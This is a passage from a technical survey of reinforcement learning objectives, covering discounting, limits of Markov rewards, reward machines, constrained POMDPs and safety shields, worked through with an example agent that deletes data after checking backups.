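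The discount γ is usually constant, but here it can differ between transitions. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounted reward, γ = 1 everywhere gives total reward, and γ = 0 on a transition excludes all later rewards. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) shows that, if one weights the starting states by how often the policy visits them, a constant discount only rescales the average reward, whereas a discount that varies by transition can change which policy is best.

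*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar set of axioms and allows discount factors above 1. In one of its examples, an agent earns 25 each time it tries to stay on a high path. It succeeds half the time and otherwise slides down to a path worth 80. With a discount factor of 1.2, the value U of trying satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent is almost sure to slip eventually.

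### The price of a lost data set

In the backup example, continuity means that the penalty for data loss is finite. Finishing is better than stopping, and stopping is better than losing the data, so there must be some nonzero probability of loss at which deleting is exactly as good as stopping. A designer can use that probability to find the penalty. Suppose finishing earns a reward of 10, each check carries a penalty of 1, and data loss carries a penalty of L. If the designer would accept a loss probability of up to p for the chance to finish, then 10(1 − p) = Lp, so p = 1% gives L = 990.

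Each plan's expected total reward follows from the probabilities of its outcomes. The two-check plan uses 1.74 checks on average, because the agent makes the second check only after a good first reading, which it gets in 74% of runs. Its expected total reward is 0.576 × 10 − 1.74 − 0.004L.

| Plan | Expected total reward | Best when L is | Loses data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 9 − 0.1L | below 35 | 10% |
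| Delete after one good reading | 6.2 − 0.02L | 35 to 136.25 | 2% |
| Delete after two good readings | 4.02 − 0.004L | 136.25 to 1005 | 0.4% |
| Stop | 0 | above 1005 | 0 |

Each threshold is the amount of work given up per loss avoided. A second check lowers the expected total reward, before any penalty for losses, by 2.18 and lowers the probability of loss by 0.016. It is therefore worth making if the penalty for a loss is more than 2.18 ÷ 0.016 = 136.25, which is the reward for nearly 14 finished jobs.

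A designer who sets L also sets a risk level, perhaps without noticing. Raising L from 130 to 140 cuts the probability of loss from 2% to 0.4%, but raising it from 140 to 1,000 changes nothing. The risk changes in jumps because, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows for agents that see the state, any fixed weighting of several rewards has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The backup problem has only four such plans worth considering, so the best plan jumps from one to the next as L rises. The last jump is the most awkward. A designer who would accept a 1% risk for the chance to finish gets an agent that checks twice and finishes in 57.6% of runs, but one who would accept only 0.9% gets L ≈ 1,101 and an agent that never starts.

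The penalty for losing data can stay fixed while the risk varies. With L = 100 and a 1% chance that the backup is corrupt, the best plan is to delete at once, which loses data in 1% of runs. At 10%, the agent should check once and accept data loss in 2% of runs, and at 30% it should check twice and accept 1.2%. In each case, the agent checks again only if the expected damage this prevents outweighs the work lost. A designer who sets a probability limit instead has to choose a new one for each kind of job to get the same behaviour.

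Prices also add up across jobs. With L = 100 and 1,000 independent data sets, the best plan for each is the one-check plan, exactly as it is for a single data set, and the expected number of losses is 20. By contrast, a 2% limit on losing anything in the whole series would stop nearly all the work. Even with two checks each, the agent could attempt only five of the jobs, since a sixth would raise the probability of a loss to 2.4%. Whether 20 lost data sets are acceptable is another matter, but the designer can see the number and raise the price. (Discounted rewards also have well-developed learning guarantees, which helps to explain their popularity.)

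### When the right action depends on an earlier one

Suppose two servers hold copies of the same data set and the agent visits one and then the other. It should delete exactly one copy, because deleting both loses the data and keeping both leaves the job undone. The state records only which server the agent is visiting, so a policy assigns one action to each server. The policies "delete, keep" and "keep, delete" are acceptable, and the other two are not.

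Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward function can separate the acceptable policies from the others in a task with this exclusive-or structure. The proof takes one line. Writing V for the total reward of a policy, D for delete and K for keep:

V(D, K) + V(K, D) = V(D, D) + V(K, K)

Both sides contain the same four rewards, one for each action on each server, so they are equal. But if both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. Discounting does not remove this contradiction, since it only changes the weight of the second visit.

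The task violates temporal γ-indifference. Keeping the second copy is better if the agent has deleted the first, and deleting it is better if the agent has kept the first. The first step therefore reverses which of the two futures is better, and no non-negative γ(t) can do that.

Abel and colleagues found similar gaps for two other kinds of task, in which the designer ranks policies or paths. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that take a task of any of the three kinds and either construct a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. A designer with a small explicit model can therefore check in advance whether a suitable reward exists.

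The usual reply is to add memory. If the state also records whether the agent has deleted the first copy, the designer can reward the opposite action on the second server. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives a systematic way to do this. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that reads the path and gives rewards that depend on its memory state, so the same transition can earn different rewards after different histories. The two servers need three memory states: "start", "deleted one" and "kept one". On the second visit, the machine gives a reward of 1 for keeping the copy if it is in "deleted one", and 1 for deleting the copy if it is in "kept one". As with the automata for temporal logic, the designer can then take the product of the machine and the environment and use ordinary algorithms on the pairs of environment state and memory state.

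A reward machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot express the rule "never make more deletions than there have been verified backups" for an agent that runs indefinitely. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that cannot fall below zero. One counter can express this rule if each verified backup adds one, each deletion subtracts one, and a deletion at zero incurs the penalty. However, adding counters means the state space can grow without bound.

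Memory is also necessary if harm and work have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues this in general. Suppose the designer discounts useful work at 0.95 per step and harm at 0.999. After 100 steps, harm weighs about 153 times as much relative to work as it did at the start, so the reward has to depend on how much time has passed.

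If the state contains the whole history, the designer can reward each step by the change in utility it causes. The rewards then add up to the utility of the complete history, whatever the utility function is, so adding memory to the state can repair any failure of temporal γ-indifference. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses the same method in learning rewards from human choices. Where the preferences break one of its axioms, it enlarges the state and action spaces until the preferences satisfy that axiom.

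Adding memory makes the problem larger, and if the memory records events that the agent cannot observe, the agent's belief has to cover the memory state too.

### Work done after a loss

Preventing an agent from making up for a loss with later work doesn't require memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh published the same formula for utility before Bowling and colleagues did, with a *reward multiplier* in place of γ(t). They show that an ordinary sum, in which the multiplier is always 1, represents the preferences only if additivity is also assumed. If the multiplier is 0 when the agent loses data, the agent keeps the reward it earned before the loss but earns none afterwards.

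However, this also multiplies later penalties by 0, so the agent has no reason to be careful after the first loss. A multiplier of 0.1 weakens that reason by cutting the penalty for further harm to a tenth. A designer who wants to reduce the rewards for later work without reducing the penalties for later harm has to use memory after all.

### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Temporal logic is not strictly more expressive than Markov rewards, even though it can express the two-server task and they can't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani et al., 2023) shows this by comparing 17 ways of specifying an objective according to which rankings of policies each can produce in a given environment.

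A formula of linear temporal logic is either true or false of a path. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, each policy produces one path, so a formula can sort policies into only two groups, while a Markov reward can rank them at three or more levels. The environment in the backup example is random, so the probability of satisfying a formula can take many values there. In one environment, limit-average reward cannot rank policies by whether they visit a particular state, although the formula "eventually visit it" and a Markov reward of 1 for the visit both can.

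Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism can both express everything the others can and be easy to optimise with current techniques. This weakens the reward hypothesis as a universal claim, but it doesn't favour probability limits in general. The choice depends on the particular goal, and for data loss with a known price per data set, a sum of rewards is enough.

### Preferences that no amount of memory can repair

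Memory does not help with preferences that break independence. Suppose a designer wants the agent to finish as often as possible while losing data in at most 1% of runs. The one-check plan loses data in 2%, so the designer prefers the two-check plan. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent does the job at all. The one-check plan then loses data in 1% of runs and finishes in 36%, while the two-check plan loses data in 0.2% and finishes in 28.8%. Both are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the one-check plan. Independence rules out this reversal, because the coin affects both plans equally.

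*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the same argument to an animal that gathers food within a risk budget, and credits the argument to Bowling and colleagues. Continuity also fails, because no mixture of the two-check plan and "delete at once" is exactly as good as stopping. As the designer increases the share of "delete at once", the mixture goes directly from better than stopping to forbidden.

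In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar Markov reward to express tasks in three classes, and find that it cannot express most tasks in any of them. When there are several objectives, it can express only a fixed linear weighting of them, such as 10 times the probability of finishing minus L times the probability of loss. On a graph of those two probabilities, plans of equal value lie on parallel straight lines, whereas a limit on the probability of loss produces a sharp corner.

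*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if the achievable outcomes form a convex set, then every efficient trade-off is optimal for some linear weighting. Randomising between plans makes the set convex. The coin toss between one and two checks is therefore optimal at L = 136.25, but so are both pure plans, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin toss. If the limit is 1.5%, one of the pure plans breaks it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) avoids such problems by replacing the single reward with several. In the two-server task, the designer could count deletions and kept copies as separate rewards and require at least one of each, which picks out exactly the acceptable policies.

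Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the limit is the problem. In the coin example, it permits a riskier deletion only because the agent does nothing in the other half of the runs, which does not help the people whose data the agent deletes. This is a good argument when harms are separate and comparable, such as when one company loses data sets of similar value. It is weaker when a law or contract sets the limit, or when the designer does not accept that the harm can be compared with other outcomes on a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* emphasises this last possibility, arguing that anyone who writes down a reward has assumed that such a scale exists for all outcomes and should ask whether it does.

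The *risk-sensitive* tasks in Skalse and Abate's study depend on more than the average total reward. Rewards can express some of these tasks if the state records past events. For example, if ten losses are more than ten times as bad as one, the designer can count losses in the state and penalise each further loss more heavily. Conditional value-at-risk is harder to express this way because it depends on which runs are among the worst few per cent, and the record of a single run doesn't show how the others turn out.

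*Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. One example is "always remain able to restore the data". A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow a restoration and penalise the rest. But these penalties are right only for that environment. If somebody removes a backup server, some states that used to allow a restoration no longer do, and the reward function still doesn't penalise them.

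Some designers would say that no amount of useful work justifies any added risk of a certain harm. This preference violates continuity but can satisfy independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), by Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, shows that without continuity the reward becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares the way a dictionary orders words. If the first number measures data loss and the second measures work, work matters only between plans with exactly the same expected loss. In the backup example, such an agent always stops, as an agent with a single-number reward does when L is above 1005. The approach is more useful where several productive plans carry exactly the same risk, for example because none of them can affect the data.

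## The case for reward under a safety constraint

An agent that ranks policies by risk of loss first and work done second will give up any amount of work for the smallest reduction in risk. A designer who finds this too strict, but does not want to include a penalty for losses in the reward, can have the agent maximise reward among the policies that keep harm within a fixed limit. The reward then has to measure only performance, since the constraint covers safety. This is useful when the reward and the limit come from different sources. A company that runs file servers can estimate what a finished cleanup is worth, while the acceptable rate of data loss may come from a contract that sets no price for it.

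The standard model is the constrained POMDP, which Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, use as the basis for a set of test environments. It adds one or more cost functions cᵢ to an ordinary POMDP, each with its own threshold dᵢ:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ for each i

### Three kinds of limit

A constrained POMDP limits the expected total cost of a run. Suppose costs are undiscounted, and a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a bad state and no other cost. The total cost is then 1 in runs with a violation and 0 in all others, so its expected value is the probability of a violation, and the constraint limits that probability. The backup example works this way because the agent can lose the data set only once.

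If losses can occur repeatedly in a run, the average total loss can differ from the probability of any loss. Suppose one agent loses a single file in 10% of runs and another loses ten files in 1% of runs. Both lose 0.1 files per run on average, but the first is ten times as likely to lose anything. When each loss adds at least 1 to the total, the undiscounted average is at least the probability of a loss, so a limit on the average also limits the probability. But a limit on the probability does not limit the average, because it allows any number of lost files in the runs that go wrong.

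Discounting can make a limit on the average too lenient, because later losses count less. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose losses all come at step 100 can lose data in 5.4% of runs and still meet a discounted limit of 0.02.

A designer can also limit the probability that the agent assigns to unsafe states at every step. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) sets two thresholds. The agent must reach a belief that gives the goal states a total probability above 1 − δ₁, and until then every belief must give the unsafe states a total probability below δ₂. In the paper's example, a robot picks up a cup from a storage area. It must become more than 80% sure that it is holding the cup, and the probability it assigns to having hit the storage must stay below 20%.

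The policy has to achieve this after every possible sequence of observations. Wang and colleagues argue that this protects better than a limit on expected cost, since the average can stay within its limit even if the agent knowingly runs a high risk after an unlucky sequence. If the agent can never leave a bad state, the belief limit also bounds the risk of the whole run, because the probability of ending in a bad state is an average of the final beliefs. If it can leave, small risks can add up. A robot with an independent 0.9% chance of brushing against an obstacle at each step always meets a 1% belief limit, but has about a 60% chance of touching an obstacle at least once in 100 steps.

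The goal threshold is also hard to meet. In the backup example, the agent must stop after a bad reading, and its belief in "finished" is then zero. So any plan that includes a check fails if "finished" is the only goal. If "stopped" also counts as a goal, the two-check plan succeeds with a 1% safety threshold, but so does stopping immediately.

To find a policy, Wang and colleagues fix a maximum number of steps and use a constraint solver to search for one sequence of actions and observations that meets both thresholds. The algorithm then tries to find suitable actions for the other possible observations. If it fails for any of them, it rules out that sequence and searches for another. When no sequences are left, it raises the maximum number of steps.

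### The best plan under a 1% limit

Suppose the contract allows data loss in at most 1% of runs. Of the four plans in the backup example, only stopping and checking twice meet this limit. Checking twice loses data in just 0.4% of runs, so more than half of the allowance goes unused. The agent can do better by choosing the one-check plan with probability q and the two-check plan otherwise. It uses the whole allowance when

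0.02q + 0.004(1 − q) = 0.01

which gives q = 0.375. The agent can leave the random choice until after the first good reading, when it deletes with probability 0.375 and otherwise checks again.

| Plan | Reward before any penalty for loss | Finishes | Loses data | Reward with L = 136.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 6.2 | 72% | 2% | 3.475 |
| Two checks | 4.02 | 57.6% | 0.4% | 3.475 |
| Mixture, q = 0.375 | 4.8375 | 63% | 1% | 3.475 |

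No policy within the limit does better than the mixture. This follows from setting the penalty L to 136.25, where no policy has an expected total reward above 3.475. A policy that loses data in at most 1% of runs has an expected penalty of at most 1.3625, so its expected reward without the penalty is at most 3.475 + 1.3625 = 4.8375, which is exactly what the mixture earns.

Under the penalty alone, these plans and the coin toss between them all tie, so the designer needs the constraint to select q = 0.375.

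The mixture would break a 1% limit on the agent's believed risk at every step, because in about 28% of runs the agent deletes when it believes the risk is 2.7%. The appropriate limit depends on whom the contract protects. An insurer of thousands of data sets cares about the overall rate of loss, but the owner of one data set may object that the agent skipped a check at random.

### Learning under a cost limit

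In larger problems nobody can list all the plans, so a learning algorithm has to find the right multiplier for the cost by trial and error. A common choice is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian multiplies the cost by an adjustable multiplier and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the multiplier when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. In the backup example, the multiplier would tend to hover around 136.25 while the agent switched between one check and two. The average over training could come close to the right mixture even if no single policy did.

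Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian and five other methods on HASARD, a benchmark built on the engine of the video game Doom, in which agents see only images. It has six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, the agent climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls. In another, it must detonate barrels without harming bystanders. The agent sees a 90-degree view in frames of 160 × 120 pixels. They trained each method five times, for 500 million steps each time.

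Plain PPO, which ignores costs, earned high rewards but incurred high costs. Treating costs as negative rewards produced a compromise that did not reliably respect the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit but often earned the lowest rewards, and it did not meet the limit consistently because its penalty weight kept changing. The most effective method overall adjusted this weight with a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also accounts for the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

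Part of the difficulty came from perception rather than the constraint. When Tomilin and colleagues coloured each object in the image by type, reward in one task rose by 21% at a similar cost. Adding depth information raised reward in the cave task by 34%. In a task about collecting health items and avoiding poison, practice on easier levels raised the final reward on the hardest level from 6.65 to 18.82 for the same amount of training, while the average cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90.

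These agents learn about costs by incurring them. In the health-item task, the agent with the PID controller first moved at random, then adopted a risky strategy with high rewards and high costs, then became too cautious, and only later found a productive policy within its budget. Such mistakes are harmless in Doom, but an agent learning on a real file server would lose data while making them.

### How a shield works when the state is hidden

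A *shield* prevents violations during training by removing dangerous actions before the agent chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that cannot see the whole state. Its shield enforces the strictest form of a reach-avoid objective, which requires the agent to reach a goal with probability 1 and have probability 0 of entering a bad state.

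The shield does not track the full belief. It tracks the *belief support*, which is the set of states that the belief gives a probability above zero. After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

B′ = { s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

This update uses only the facts about which transitions and observations are possible, so the designer doesn't need to know their probabilities.

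A support is *winning* if some policy that starts from it meets the reach-avoid objective. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses the fact that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so making a bad outcome less likely doesn't help as long as it remains possible. Any subset of a winning support is also winning, since the agent has fewer possibilities to handle.

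Combining two winning supports can produce one that is not winning. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows which door the tiger is behind can safely open the other one. An agent that can't rule out either door has no safe choice, and it can never rule one out by listening, because what it hears is sometimes wrong.

A *winning region* is a set of winning supports. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow, whatever the agent observes next, is also in the region. An agent that takes only allowed actions never enters a bad state, however it chooses among them.

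A shield alone doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, because a shielded agent could wander safely forever. Carr and colleagues show that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it is *fair*, meaning that it tries every permitted action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. An agent that gives every permitted action some chance of being chosen is fair, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

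In the backup example, let "data lost" be the bad state and let both "finished" and "stopped" count as goals. No number of good readings removes "corrupt" from the support, so the shield never permits deletion, and the agent never loses data or finishes a job. If the check never made mistakes, one good reading would reduce the support to {intact}. The shield would then permit deletion, and the agent could finish in 90% of runs and never lose data. This kind of shield is useful when the agent's sensors can rule out danger completely.

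### Computing the winning region

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. One maze in Junges and colleagues' tests has only 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, too many to examine one by one. An algorithm can always decide whether a given support is winning, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Junges and colleagues instead use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a policy that looks only at the latest observation. It has one variable for each observation and action, which is true if the policy may take that action after that observation, and one for each state, which is true if the agent may get there. The formula imposes four conditions:

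- The policy permits at least one action after each observation.
- The agent never gets to a bad state.
- If the agent may get to a state and the policy permits an action there, the agent may also get to every state that can follow.
- Every state that the agent may get to has some path to a goal. To ensure this, the solver gives each state a rank, and at least one possible next state must have a lower rank.

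If the solver finds a solution, the states that the agent may get to and that share an observation together form a winning support.

A policy that looks only at the latest observation is often too simple. In Junges and colleagues' example maze, three cells look the same, but the agent has to go north from two of them and south from the third. Their algorithm handles this by reusing its earlier results. When the solver finds a winning policy, the algorithm adds a new action, "follow this policy from here on", which counts as success from the states the policy covers and as failure elsewhere. In the maze, the solver first finds a policy for the two cells to the north. An agent in one of the two matching cells can then go north and follow that policy.

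The algorithm repeats this until the solver finds no new winning support. Every support it finds is winning, but it may miss some, and the shield then forbids actions that are safe. For the 65-state maze, it took 30 seconds to find a region of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ supports. Junges and colleagues also tried a standard model checker, which is guaranteed to find the largest region. It finished within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory on only three of twelve problems.

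### What shields did in experiments

Carr and colleagues trained agents with five learning algorithms in six grid worlds, where the agents had to avoid traps, dodge moving robots or reach an exit before running out of fuel. The table gives their results for REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy after complete episodes. The violation counts are averages over the six worlds for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

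| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm that the software works, but they are weak evidence about real environments because the shield had a correct model of each world. The last row is more informative. Carr and colleagues phased out the shield by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. This let the agent learn from occasional mistakes while the shield still blocked most of them, and the agent later behaved far more safely than one trained without a shield.

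Shields often improved performance as well. In one maze, an agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded agent moving at random reached the exit after about 47. A learner has to reach the exit at least occasionally to learn that it earns a reward. In a world with patrolling robots, an unshielded learner settled in a corner where no robot could catch it, because being caught carried a penalty of 1,000 points. It lost 1 point per step until the episode ended and scored about −100, when the best possible score was 991.

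The gain was small in a world where the agent had to escape from a faster robot. The shield rarely restricted the agent there, and many of the actions it blocked carried very little risk. An agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

Large models remain a problem for this method. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the states just outside its border, so that its shield can check whether leaving is safe. The agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it. For a 16 × 16 maze, this cut the computation from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. A 20 × 20 maze took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield did not finish in 100,000.

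They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. Their own figures suggest less: among the models whose full size they list, the largest that a single shield could handle has 10,368 states and the largest that divided shields could handle has 49,235. Agents with divided shields succeeded in 75% of runs during learning and 95% afterwards, compared with 90% and 95% for a single shield and 25% and 40% for no shield. They had no violations either. (The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from the earlier study, although this one used four worlds instead of six, so they are probably not a new measurement.)

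### Shields that allow some risk

A shield that permits no risk at all is useless in the backup example, where the contract allows a 1% chance of loss. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget instead. For each state s, they first compute β(s), a close upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. They then add to the state a number q, the risk that the agent may still take, which starts at the overall limit. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the budget q(s′) that it will have in each possible next state, under two conditions:

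Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The condition on the sum prevents the agent from allocating more risk than its budget allows. The condition with β ensures the agent can always stay within its remaining budget. At each step, the agent can take a single action or choose randomly between two. If it chooses randomly, the sum is an average over both actions.

The method assumes that the agent sees the state and that the designer knows all the probabilities relevant to safety. But the backup example has so few reachable beliefs that one can treat each belief as a visible state. The budget starts at 1%. The agent stops after a bad first reading, which uses none of the budget, so it can assign all of it to the 74% of runs with a good first reading. This gives each of those runs a budget of 0.01 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35%. Deleting after the good reading would use 2.70%, and checking again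 would use 0.54% on average. The agent can therefore delete with probability 0.375 and check again otherwise, which is the best mixture under the contract.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that uses only the augmented state stays within the risk limit during and after training. They tested the method on a media-streaming task, several grid worlds and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and another constrained learner. Those two seemed to learn the constraint but did not optimise the reward well. The shielded agent sometimes learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO, especially where the shortest route was also the most dangerous.

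A budget for the whole run still lets the agent enter a very risky state if that is unlikely enough. Ohlmann and colleagues can prevent this with nested probability limits written in PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). These limits do for visible states roughly what a belief limit does for hidden ones.

The method adds promises to each state, such as "from here, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.6". Simple inequalities link the promises at each state to those at the next states, and if all the inequalities hold, the whole rule holds. The algorithm starts with promises that the agent can keep with certainty and works backwards to find others. For the rules it covers, it finds a suitable policy whenever some policy can satisfy them with at least a small margin. However, it assumes that the agent sees the state.

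Ohlmann and colleagues tested this approach on two small grids in which a robot crosses a slippery floor with unsafe edges. On one, the best policy took a corridor where the robot was more likely, on average, to go over an edge, but less likely to enter a cell from which an accident was hard to avoid. A designer who wants few accidents overall would therefore choose a different route from one who wants the robot to stay out of dangerous situations.

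### What a constraint cannot do

A shield needs a model of which transitions are possible. If the objective is only to avoid bad states, the model must contain every transition that can happen. Extra transitions only make the shield more restrictive. For a reach-avoid objective, Carr and colleagues' guarantee requires exactly the right set of transitions, because the agent's only path to the goal in the model might use a transition that doesn't exist in reality.

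A shield can be worthless if its model leaves out a possibility. Suppose the designer of the backup agent wrongly believes that a corrupt backup never passes a check. After one good reading, the shield's support is {intact}, so it permits deletion. An agent that follows the one-check plan then loses data in 2% of runs, even though the shield is supposed to guarantee zero risk. Leaving probabilities out of the model avoids errors in their values, but the guarantee then depends on correctly distinguishing very unlikely events from impossible ones. If the designer treats everything as possible, the shield may permit nothing useful.

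A constraint also gives the agent no reason to stay below the limit. Under a 1% limit, the backup agent uses the full 1%, even though a second check in every run would reduce losses to 0.4%. A designer who cares about those extra losses can add a penalty to the reward and keep the limit. With a penalty of L = 200 and a 1% limit, the agent always checks twice and stays well within the limit. If the probability of corruption rose to 30%, an agent with only the penalty would still check twice and delete, losing data in 1.2% of runs. The limit would then make it turn down one job in six.

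## Can a reachability objective be turned into a reward?

Most reinforcement learning software accepts only a reward function. A designer who wants to keep the probability of data loss below some limit therefore has to express that probability as a sum of rewards. This can be done exactly, but only with a discount factor of 1, and most learning algorithms use a smaller one.

### One payment and no discount

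Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time a run enters the target set X, and 0 at every other step. A run that reaches X earns a total of 1, and a run that never reaches it earns 0. The expected total reward is therefore

1 × Pr(Reach(X)) + 0 × (1 − Pr(Reach(X))) = Pr(Reach(X))

The equation holds for each policy, whether or not the agent can see the state. For a set of bad states, the reward is −1, so the expected total is minus the probability of harm. The one-check plan in the backup example has an expected total of −0.02.

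A reachability objective counts only the first time a run enters the target, but an ordinary Markov reward repeats whenever the run re-enters it. With a reward of 1 per entry, an agent that enters three times in 20% of runs would average 0.6 and score higher than an agent that enters once in 50% of runs. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by adding a sink state that the run never leaves. Every target state leads to the sink, and that transition gives a reward of 1. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) instead keeps the run in the target once it enters and gives the reward on entry. This version would miss a run that starts in the target, so the paper assumes that no run does.

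A sink cuts off everything that happens after the target. If the agent still has other data sets to look after, the designer can keep the original environment and add one bit of memory that records whether the run has entered the target. This is the smallest automaton product. For a reach-avoid objective, the designer also sends the bad states to a sink, but with no reward.

Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, used this encoding to do model checking with a general-purpose POMDP solver. They set the solver's discount factor to 1, so that its bounds on expected reward were also bounds on the probability of success. On a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to visit two places and avoid a third, the solver computed bounds of 0.904 and 0.914 on the highest achievable probability. About 90% of 10,000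 simulated runs of a policy for this task succeeded.

They apply the same method to every LTL formula by treating accepting end components as the target. When states are hidden, this can overestimate the probability of satisfying rules about infinite runs, as in the example by Zhou and colleagues.

### What a discount factor changes

Designers often discount anyway, because many algorithms are guaranteed to converge only if the discount factor γ is below 1. Ho and colleagues show that HSVI2, a widely used POMDP solver, can loop forever when γ = 1.

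With discounting, a run that reaches the target after k steps earns γᵏ instead of 1, so a policy's score is lower than its probability of success. Ho and colleagues point out that the gap can be arbitrarily large. At γ = 0.95, a policy that always reaches the target but takes 100 steps scores about 0.006.

Low scores do no harm if they still rank policies correctly. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the ranking is correct when every run has the same length H and the reward comes at the end, because each policy's score is then γᴴ times its probability of success. If runs can end early, the score also depends on when they end, and an agent may accept a lower probability of success to finish sooner. For runs of at most H steps, Adalat and colleagues show that a discount factor of at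 least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps every score within ξ of the true probability. With H = 1,000 and ξ = 0.01, that is about 0.99999.

The discounted score is the probability of a different event. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets it as the probability of reaching the target before a random deadline implied by discounting. At γ = 0.95 the agent has about 20 steps on average, so it tries to reach the target quickly even though the environment has no such deadline.

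### A fast route and a slow one

The problem appears even in an environment with four states: a start, a waiting state, a target and a dead end. From the start, the fast route leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to the dead end otherwise. The slow route leads to the waiting state, which the agent leaves for the target with probability 0.02 at each step. The slow route therefore reaches the target eventually with probability 1, and a designer who cares only about reaching the target should want the agent to take it.

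If reaching the target after k steps earns γᵏ, the scores are:

Fast route: 0.9γ

Slow route: 0.02γ² + 0.02 × 0.98γ³ + … = 0.02γ² ÷ (1 − 0.98γ)

| Discount factor | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.262 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.658 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two formulas are equal at γ = 0.9 ÷ 0.902, or about 0.9978, and the slow route scores higher only when γ is above that. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the wrong route scores higher.

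When the target is a bad state, discounting favours delay instead of speed. Suppose entering it carries a penalty of 1. The slow route still leads there with certainty, while the fast route leads there with probability 0.3 and is otherwise safe forever. At γ = 0.95, the expected discounted penalty is 0.285 on the fast route and 0.262 on the slow one. The agent therefore chooses the slow route, where harm is certain but comes later.

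### Why no fixed discount factor is enough

A designer who knows the figure of 0.02 can set γ to 0.999 and get the right route. But agents usually learn by trial and error because nobody knows the transition probabilities. If the agent leaves the waiting state with probability q per step, the slow route has the lower expected discounted reward whenever q is below 9(1 − γ) ÷ γ. This threshold is about 0.009 at γ = 0.999 and about 0.0009 at γ = 0.9999. For any γ below 1, there is an environment where the agent leaves the waiting state so slowly that the wrong route has the higher expected discounted reward.

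*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur et al., 2021) proves that replacing a single reward with a more complex reward scheme would not help. The paper requires a translation to be chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities and to give optimal policies whatever those probabilities are. No reward machine with discounted rewards meets this requirement for reachability or for avoidance.

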